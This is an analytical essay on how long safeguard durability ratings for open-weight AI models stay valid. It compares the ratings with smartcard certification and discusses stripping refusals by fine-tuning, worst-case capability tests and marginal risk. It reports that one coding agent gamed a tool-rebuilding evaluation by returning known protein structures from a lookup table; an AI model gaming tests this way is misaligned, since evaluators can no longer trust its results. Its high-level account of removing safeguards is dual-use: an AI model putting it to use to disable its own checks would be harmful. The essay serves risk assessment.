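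## How long could a rating stay true?

A durability rating describes what the testers had achieved by the time they stopped. Later, somebody may find an attack the testers missed, or a known attack may become easier to carry out. Both have happened to certified products.

### Certified products that failed

In January 2017, researchers at Masaryk University and two partner organisations discovered that many Infineon security chips generated weak RSA keys. RSA, a common method of encrypting and signing data, pairs each secret key with a public one. The flaw, known as ROCA, let an attacker calculate the secret key from the public one without access to the device. *Public disclosure*, by the university's cryptography research centre, CRoCS, dates the flaw to 2012 or earlier and reports it in devices certified under both Common Criteria and FIPS 140-2.

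The weakness was in a fast method for finding the large prime numbers that RSA needs. According to Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function*, the German agency BSI had certified the method as part of a software library, and nobody found a mathematical weakness during certification. Infineon stresses that the researchers had to develop new mathematics, which is a fair defence of the evaluators. But the researchers first noticed the problem by studying the statistics of many keys from various cards, which an evaluator could also have done.

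The Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) puts the number of affected chips at a billion or more, including those in 800,000 Estonian ID cards. Estonia suspended the cards' digital certificates, which link each key to its owner, and let people update their cards online.

The chips' security certificates changed much less. *Comparing certificates*, from sec-certs, shows that a new certificate for one chip began on 5 September 2017, seven months after Infineon learned of the flaw, and ran for five years. It was matched to the affected version of the RSA library. BSI (2018) and BSI (2020) certified the chip again, and their titles listed both that version and a newer one. These certificates may well have been correct, since the library's other functions were sound and a title doesn't show which functions the evaluators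 covered. But a buyer who read only the title couldn't have known whether key generation was safe.

Another flaw in Infineon's software went unnoticed for longer. Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, extracted the secret key from a YubiKey, a small device for logging in to online accounts. The flaw was a calculation whose duration depended on a secret number. Roche estimates that it survived for 14 years, through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the two highest levels of vulnerability analysis. His project took two years, with long breaks, and he didn't have access to the source code, which evaluators can read. The attack requires a few minutes of measurements on the opened device, and Roche thinks equipment costing about €10,000 is enough.

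Roche told Infineon about the flaw in April 2024, and the company had a working fix by late July. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that BSI then issued three new certificates for TPMs (the security chips in many computers) with updated software. BSI's *Zertifizierte Produkte* dates two of them to October. BSI was still analysing other products, and its published answers don't mention withdrawing any certificates. Most chips already in use can't receive a new library, according to Roche, so they will stay vulnerable until their owners replace them. He still advises people to keep using the devices, because logging in without one is riskier.

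A certificate can remain accurate after an attack succeeds. The hardware and basic firmware of the IBM 4758, a module that banks used to protect keys, reached Level 4 under the first version of FIPS 140 in 1998. Three years later, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton at the University of Cambridge extracted keys through the interface of the module's banking software, which the validation didn't cover. IBM fixed the flaw with a software update, and the Level 4 certificate still correctly described the hardware.

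Electronic safe locks have a similar problem. In August 2025, two researchers showed that they could open safes fitted with a widely used Securam lock, more than a year after telling the company. Securam told WIRED that it would fix new locks but wouldn't update those already in use, so owners who wanted the fix would have to buy a new lock. Locks are certified separately, so a safe can keep its TL-30 label even if somebody can open its lock in seconds.

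### How often does this happen?

*sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) compared 5,356 Common Criteria certificates with a US database of publicly known vulnerabilities. The paper's software matched at least one vulnerability to 362 products, about 7%. About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after the product was certified.

The true share is probably higher, because not all flaws get into the database and smartcard makers rarely use it. But about one in ten of the product matches was wrong, and some of the flaws may have been in parts that the certificate didn't cover.

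Stricter evaluation seems to help somewhat. Products that passed a higher level of vulnerability analysis tended to have flaws that were less severe (a rank correlation of −0.34), though hardly fewer of them (−0.08). Different kinds of product tend to be evaluated at different levels, so the evaluation itself may not explain all of the difference.

### How certification schemes keep up

Certification bodies revise their rules as attackers improve. ENISA has to update its smartcard scoring document whenever necessary, and the document's history lists four versions between October 2022 and February 2025. Even without a revision, a score can fall because equipment gets cheaper. The laser attack in the earlier example scored 22 points with a specialised workstation. If the workstation's price fell below €10,000, it would count as standard equipment, and the attack would lose two points for identification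 and two for exploitation. The attack would then score 18 points, and the card would drop from Enhanced-Basic to Basic.

Changes to the product are a separate problem. Under Common Criteria, a manufacturer can make small changes, including some bug fixes, without repeating the evaluation. It submits an analysis of their impact, and the certification body publishes a short maintenance report. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 such reports for products in which somebody had found a vulnerability since certification. One manufacturer took three years to fix three flaws that had been public before the product was certified. Another left a vulnerable feature in place and changed the manual to make sure users kept it switched off. Several manufacturers argued that a flaw was outside the scope of the certificate, but their reasons were in the impact analyses, which are confidential.

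An expiry date forces a new review even if nobody has reported a problem. The Infineon certificates from 2017 and 2020 each ran for five years, and BSI lists certificates separately once they have expired or are more than five years old. NIST applied the same idea to a whole standard when it scheduled the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to move to its historical list in September 2026. US agencies can keep using modules on that list in existing systems if they accept the risk, but they shouldn't choose them for new systems.

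A certification body can also end a certificate early, but outsiders often can't find out why. Janovsky and colleagues found 43 certificates that were valid for less than a year, and only two of the products had a known vulnerability. They recommend publishing the reason each time. A-SIT's *Historical QSCD Certificates*, an Austrian list of devices for legally binding electronic signatures, does give reasons. It marks 27 of its 34 entries as "surveillance ended" and the other seven as expired, but readers still can't tell whether anybody had found a flaw. An issuer of durability ratings would do better to distinguish "attack found" from "test out of date" and "developer stopped paying for tests".

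### Which remedies work for released weights?

Retesting works better for open weights than for smartcards. A laboratory retesting a chip needs samples and usually the manufacturer's confidential documents. Anybody can retest a published model years later without asking the developer, and the result applies to every copy of the original file because all copies are identical. If the first laboratory kept its attack scripts, the second test may also be much cheaper.

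The developer of an open-weight model can publish a second version with stronger safeguards, and honest users may switch to it, but attackers will keep the first. Estonia, by contrast, could update its ID cards and suspend their digital certificates, which made stolen keys much less useful.

This also changes when researchers should announce a successful attack. The researchers who discovered ROCA agreed to wait eight months before publishing, and several large manufacturers used the time to prepare updates. Open weights can't be fixed with an update after release, but a shorter delay might still help defenders and hosting companies prepare. The researchers could also report that the grade had fallen without publishing the method, though attackers would still learn that an easier one exists.

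### Why attacks get cheaper

**Better methods** can quickly reduce the cost of an attack. In mid-October 2017, CRoCS estimated that calculating a 2,048-bit RSA key from a vulnerable chip would cost about $40,000 at worst and about $20,000 on average. Three weeks later, Ars Technica's *Flaw crippling millions of crypto keys is worse than first disclosed* (2017) reported that the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange thought graphics cards might bring the average down to $2,000. Their figure covers only electricity, while CRoCS used the price of renting processors, so the real fall was probably less than tenfold. Even so, a buyer who had relied on the first estimate would have needed a new one within a month.

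Removing refusals was already quick and is still getting faster. In 2024, Dmitrii Volkov reported in *Badllama 3* that it took 30 minutes on one graphics processor for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. In 2026, the journalists who used Heretic needed under ten minutes for Llama 3.3, which is the same size.

**Cheaper computation** makes a rating outdated more gradually. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing performance a dollar buys grows about 1.4-fold a year, and that better training methods reduce the computation needed for a given level of model performance about threefold a year. If both trends continue, the cost of training a model to that level falls about 4.2-fold a year.

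**AI agents** could reduce the need for human expertise. An agent can write fine-tuning code, run it, read the results and try different settings, which is much of what an engineer would do when removing a safeguard. The smartcard table gives a rough estimate of the effect. The most demanding attack on a model in the earlier illustration scored 20 points, including seven for experts in several fields and six for more than four months of work. If an agent enabled a merely proficient person to finish in under a month, expertise would score two and time three, and the total would fall to 12, below the 16 required for the lowest smartcard rating.

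Open models may supply this help. A developer who publishes a model that is good at machine learning also gives attackers an assistant for removing safeguards, including those of the next model. If the assistant refuses, attackers can use an older model whose refusals have already been removed.

These causes affect different parts of the cost. Suppose an attack costs $1 million, of which $700,000 pays for experts, $200,000 for data and $100,000 for computing. If the price of computing falls by two-thirds, the total falls only to about $933,000. If agents instead do the experts' work for a tenth of the price, the total falls to $370,000, and data becomes the largest expense. Safeguards based on filtered training data might therefore keep their ratings longer than others, if suitable data stays scarce.

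Agents also help testers, and might let a laboratory that could run only one round of attacks a year run one every month. But if the laboratory tests without agents while attackers use them, its grades will be too high from the start.

### A depreciation example

If removing a safeguard costs C today and the cost falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years it is

C / r^t.

The table applies this to a safeguard that costs $1 million to remove.

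| Yearly fall in cost | After one year | After three years | Time until the cost is $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | $714,000 | $364,000 | 13.7 years |
| 3-fold | $333,000 | $37,000 | 4.2 years |
| 4.2-fold | $238,000 | $13,500 | 3.2 years |
| 10-fold | $100,000 | $1,000 | 2 years |

The rates in the table are assumptions. The first and third come from Epoch AI's estimates, but those describe the cost of training models. Nobody appears to have measured how fast the cost of removing a durable safeguard falls, partly because there have been few durable safeguards. After three years, the slowest and fastest rates give costs that differ by a factor of more than 360.

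The cost of training a comparable model without safeguards from scratch also limits how long any safeguard can help, because an attacker has no reason to spend more than that on removing it. If the training costs $10 million today and the price falls 4.2-fold a year, it will cost about $32,000 after four years. From then on, an attacker could get around even a perfect safeguard for no more than $32,000 in computing, although training from scratch also takes data and skill.

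Steady rates leave out sudden discoveries. For 14 years, the evaluators of Infineon's chips had no sign that the key was exposed, and then one researcher published an attack that takes a few minutes at the device. A rating for a model could fail in the same way. If there is a 20% chance each year that somebody will publish a cheap attack, the chance that nobody has done so after three years is

0.8³ = 51%,

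and after five years it is 33%. An expiry date helps with the gradual fall in cost. To deal with a sudden discovery, the issuer has to watch for new attacks and withdraw the rating when one succeeds.

### Dates, margins and expiry

The simplest remedy is to date the grade, as in "no break found for $100,000 in November 2026, using version 3 of the attack list and the agents available then." Readers can then see how old the evidence is, whereas an undated grade sounds permanent. The dated statement stays true after somebody finds a cheaper attack, although it becomes less useful.

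A safety margin allows for the expected fall in cost. If a safeguard has to remain too expensive for an attacker with budget B for T years, removing it today must cost at least

B × r^T.

To keep out attackers with $10,000 for three years, a safeguard would have to cost $270,000 to defeat today if that cost falls threefold a year, or $10 million if it falls tenfold. An attacker who already has the data could defeat the filtering that O'Brien and colleagues tested for less than a thousandth of the lower figure.

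The same calculation gives an expiry date. The grade should expire when the expected cost reaches the budget of the attackers it is meant to keep out:

T = ln(C/B) / ln r.

A rating for a safeguard that costs $1 million to remove would hold against an attacker with $10,000 for 4.2 years at the threefold rate and two years at the tenfold rate. An issuer that doesn't know the rate should choose the shorter period, and could extend it if the safeguard passes a retest. The five-year term of the Infineon certificates would be too long at either rate, because after five years removing the safeguard would cost about $4,100 at the slower rate and $10 at the faster one.

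Expiry can still affect some decisions after release. A company that offers the model to customers would have to retest it or switch to another, and a developer couldn't cite the old grade when publishing a new version. Security teams and public agencies could plan on the assumption that many more people will be able to use the model without its safeguards after the expiry date.

But expiry protects the owner of a FIPS module much better than it protects the public from an open-weight model. An agency can make its keys safer by replacing a module that moves to the historical list. The people at risk from a stripped model usually have no say in whether anyone runs it, and attackers don't need a valid certificate. Before release, a reviewer therefore has to allow for the later decline in the cost of removing the safeguard. If defenders need 18 months to prepare, a safeguard that costs $1 million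 to remove today should count as costing about $190,000, or about $32,000 at the tenfold rate.

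## Would it be better to rate the model with its safeguards removed?

A reviewer who can't predict how fast attacks will get cheaper could assume that the safeguards will fail and ask how much harm the model could do without them. In a worst-case capability test, the tester removes the safeguards, tries to make the model as good as possible at dangerous tasks, and compares it with other models or human experts.

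The assumption is reasonable for most current models. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. OpenAI planned for this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025, and hundreds of versions without refusals have appeared since, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

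*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's test, which assumed an attacker who had strong machine-learning skills, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who couldn't train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

The researchers attacked gpt-oss-120b with reinforcement learning, which reinforces a model's high-scoring attempts at many tasks. Rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests brought refusals close to zero without making it worse at general science questions. For biology, the researchers also trained it to use a web browser and to find errors that another model had inserted into laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they gave it a terminal and 264 hacking exercises.

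On a set of long questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. The fine-tuned version scored higher than the experts, who got about 20%. Testing only the released version would not have shown how well the model could answer. The fine-tuned model still did worse than experts at finding errors in protocols.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions the company wanted to answer before release. The first was whether attackers could raise the model to "High" capability, which in biology means meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. OpenAI compared fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had already judged to be below High. Fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. The two performed about equally on four tests run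 with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity.

The second question was whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. On most of the tests, at least one of three existing open models, from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, scored at or near the level of gpt-oss before the attack. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest, averaging three to five points more than DeepSeek's model on the SecureBio tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to biological risk. They hadn't fine-tuned the other models, so they probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added.

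The cybersecurity training achieved little. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, ran a similar test in 2026 on its open models Inkling and Inkling-Small. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains that the company doesn't regard refusals as a durable safeguard, so it fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests. Both that document and the company's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) report that these versions gave no help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats beyond what existing open models give. But neither document gives scores for these versions or mentions training them to get better at biology or hacking, as OpenAI did with its own model,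 so outsiders can't tell how close the test came to the worst case.

### The safety gap

FAR.AI proposed a related measure in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025). The safety gap is the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. Testing this directly would require a collection of dangerous questions with expert answers, which would itself be dangerous to publish. The researchers therefore estimate it from two separate tests:

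dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance.

Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions on a subject such as biology that the model gets right. The software records the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability, so a refusal doesn't affect the score. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers.

The researchers tested five Llama-3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. Accuracy in biology rose with size from about 55% to about 85%, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. The released models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while versions without safeguards complied with up to 95%. Fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests and answers was enough to remove the safeguards.

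Suppose that stripping a model raises compliance from 4% to 90%, whatever its size. The gap is then

0.55 × (0.90 − 0.04) = 0.47

for the smallest model and

0.85 × (0.90 − 0.04) = 0.73

for the largest. The gap grows because larger models know more and stripping makes that knowledge available. Qwen-2.5 models showed the same pattern. With their safeguards in place, most of the models looked about equally safe regardless of size.

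The safety gap shows how much danger a test of the released version would miss, but it would make a poor grade because a very dangerous model with no safeguards has a gap of zero. For a release decision, the stripped model's capability matters more than the gap. Even that score needs careful interpretation, because a model that guesses every answer and complies with every request would score about 0.25. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025) also warns that its small datasets may not fully reveal what a model can do.

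### The cheapest other route

A burglar who wants a particular diamond has to open the safe it is in, but someone who wants dangerous knowledge may also find it in another open model, a textbook or a tool that somebody can rebuild. Reviewers therefore often ask about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what is already available.

Suppose that removing a model's safeguard costs S, and the cheapest other way to get the same help costs R. Before the release, an attacker has to pay R. Afterwards, they can pay whichever is lower. The release therefore saves them

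R − min(S, R).

If R is $50,000 and S is $200, the release saves the attacker $49,800. If S is $50,000 or more, it saves them nothing. Raising S from $50,000 to $1 million would improve the safeguard's durability rating without making anybody safer, at least until the other route gets more expensive.

R depends on the attacker. A virologist may get everything they need from published papers, while a novice may need a model to explain what went wrong in an experiment. The two routes must also offer equivalent help, which is difficult to establish. Tse and colleagues note that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing alternatives.

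Every release can also lower R for the next one. If ten developers in turn publish models that each score three points higher on a dangerous task than the best open model so far, each can say it added very little, but together they have added 30 points. Tse and colleagues warn about this accumulation, as do Wallace and colleagues. A reviewer therefore also needs an absolute limit that doesn't change when somebody else publishes a model.

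### Can an AI agent rebuild the tool?

*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), published in October by the UK's AI Security Institute and SecureBio, tested one alternative route by asking four AI coding agents to rebuild three biological AI tools. The agents received training data and either the abstract or the full text of the paper describing the tool. They had 12 hours on one modest graphics processor and no internet access. The researchers expressed each rebuilt tool's score as a percentage of the original's and averaged three attempts per agent.

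| Tool | What it does | Average scores with the full paper | Mean cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A closed-source tool, not named | Designs drug-like molecules | 99% to 101% | $12.73 |
| ProteinMPNN | Designs amino acid sequences for a given protein shape | 77% to 110% | $19.22 |
| RFdiffusion3 | Generates new protein structures | No clear reproduction | $31.24 |

The closed-source tool is the most relevant here, because its developer had published a description but withheld the code and weights. Keeping the details of a method secret may not help much either. For ProteinMPNN, agents that saw only the abstract averaged 84.5%, compared with 92.2% for those with the full paper. Some agents may have remembered ProteinMPNN from training, since an automated judge found signs of this in 17 of the 24 ProteinMPNN attempts, compared with only three of 24 for the closed-source tool.

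RFdiffusion3 was the most complex of the three. One agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored about 100% by returning known protein structures from a lookup table instead of building a working tool. Claude Opus 5's best attempts scored about 60%, but almost none of their proteins contained a beta sheet, a common structural element found in 98% of the original tool's proteins. The time limit may have been too short, because the original training code also failed to produce a useful tool in 12 hours.

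An agent could score 100% without fully replacing a tool. For the closed-source tool, the score was the share of outputs that were chemically valid molecules, which is weak evidence that the molecules would do anything useful. The researchers also supplied the training data, which a real attacker would have to find. Muthupandiyan and colleagues suggest that controlling access to data deserves more attention.

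It took at most $79 of computing to restore the knowledge that Maiwald and colleagues had filtered out of their largest protein model. An attempt to rebuild one of the two simpler tools cost less than $20. The tools do different things, so these prices don't show whether restoring or rebuilding is cheaper for any one tool. Neither price includes the data, and both routes would cost more if the data were hard to get.

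Better agents could also make it easier both to remove a safeguard and to rebuild the tool without it. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that agents could help people either modify existing biological tools or build harmful ones. If rebuilding the tool gets easier as quickly as removing the safeguard, the easier removal may add no marginal risk, though the absolute risk would still rise.

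### What a worst-case test can miss

Worst-case tests need a strong attacker, just as durability tests do. OpenAI ran its tests with the training software it uses for its own leading models, which a small developer doesn't have. Almost anybody can remove refusals, but making a model better at a specialist task takes good data, expertise and computing power. If the testers lack these, the model will look safer than it is.

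Even a strong team can miss something, so simulated tampering shows only that a model can do at least as much as the testers got it to do. This is strictly a higher lower bound on what attackers could extract from the model, although Tse and colleagues call it a tighter upper bound. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used small training sets and simple tools, and may have underestimated what gpt-oss could do.

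Later attackers may also get more out of the same weights. In the hacking tests, gpt-oss often managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up on promising approaches. Better software around the model might correct some of these mistakes. More computation can help too. AISI found that raising the limit on AI agents' computation changes their measured capability. Wallace and colleagues found no benefit in biology from letting several copies of the model vote on an answer, but they estimated that the model would solve 75% of the hardest hacking exercises if given 367 attempts at each. An attacker could make that many attempts unnoticed when searching public code for weaknesses, but probably not when attacking a live system.

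A worst-case test also produces the same result whether removing the safeguards takes an afternoon or a year. If reviewers used only this test, developers would have little reason to make safeguards last.

### Two models, two decisions

Consider two hypothetical models, and suppose that the best open model already available answers 45% of a set of dangerous biology questions correctly.

The first model has ordinary refusals that anybody can remove for $10. Without them, it answers 40% of the questions. Its durability rating would be very low, but a worst-case test would give no reason to withhold the model, since an attacker would do better with the existing one.

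The second model answered 70% of the questions when the developer tested it before adding the safeguard. Testers then spent $1 million trying to remove the safeguard and failed. A reviewer who relied on the durability rating might approve the release, while one who relied on the worst-case test would refuse.

For the first model, the worst-case test is clearly the better guide, and nobody needs to pay for a durability test. The decision about the second model is harder. If the reviewer expects another open model whose refusals anybody can strip to reach 70% within six months, the safeguard only has to last until then to keep the marginal risk low. If no such model is likely for years, the safeguard has to last for years, and a test that ended after $1 million of spending is weak evidence that it will. In either case, the reviewer needs both the stripped model's score and an estimate of how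 long the safeguard will hold.

### Filtered data blurs the line

It is fairly clear what a model without safeguards is when the safeguards are refusals, but not when they consist of filtered training data. If a tester removes only the refusals, the model will still lack the dangerous knowledge. If the tester also fine-tunes it on the missing papers, it may gain that knowledge, but the test then partly measures how well the filtering resists tampering. There is also no earlier, unfiltered version to test.

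OpenAI's study illustrates the problem. The company roughly halved the data from several biology-related sources when it trained gpt-oss. To test the effect, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a similarly capable model for which OpenAI had not made this reduction. After training to remove refusals, the two did about equally well in biology, so the reduction had apparently made little difference. But the researchers did not train gpt-oss on the removed documents, which they say might have improved it further. Thinking Machines suggests that a capable model might also work out some of the missing knowledge by general reasoning.

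A rating could deal with this by reporting the stripped model's capability at several attack budgets. The invented figures below show the share of dangerous questions that a model answers correctly after the best attack within each budget, which includes the cost of data.

| Attacker's budget | Model with refusals only | Model with refusals and filtered data |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | 2% |
| $10 | 60% | 25% |
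| $1,000 | 62% | 35% |
| $100,000 | 65% | 60% |

The same series of attacks can produce both a worst-case result, which is the percentage at a chosen budget, and a durability rating, which is the budget at which the percentage reaches a chosen limit. If the limit is 50%, the first model's safeguard fails at $10 or less, while the second's fails somewhere between $1,000 and $100,000. Testers with budgets of $10 and $100,000 would report similar worst cases for the first model, but 25% and 60% respectively for the second, so the second model's result means little unless the testers also publish their budget.
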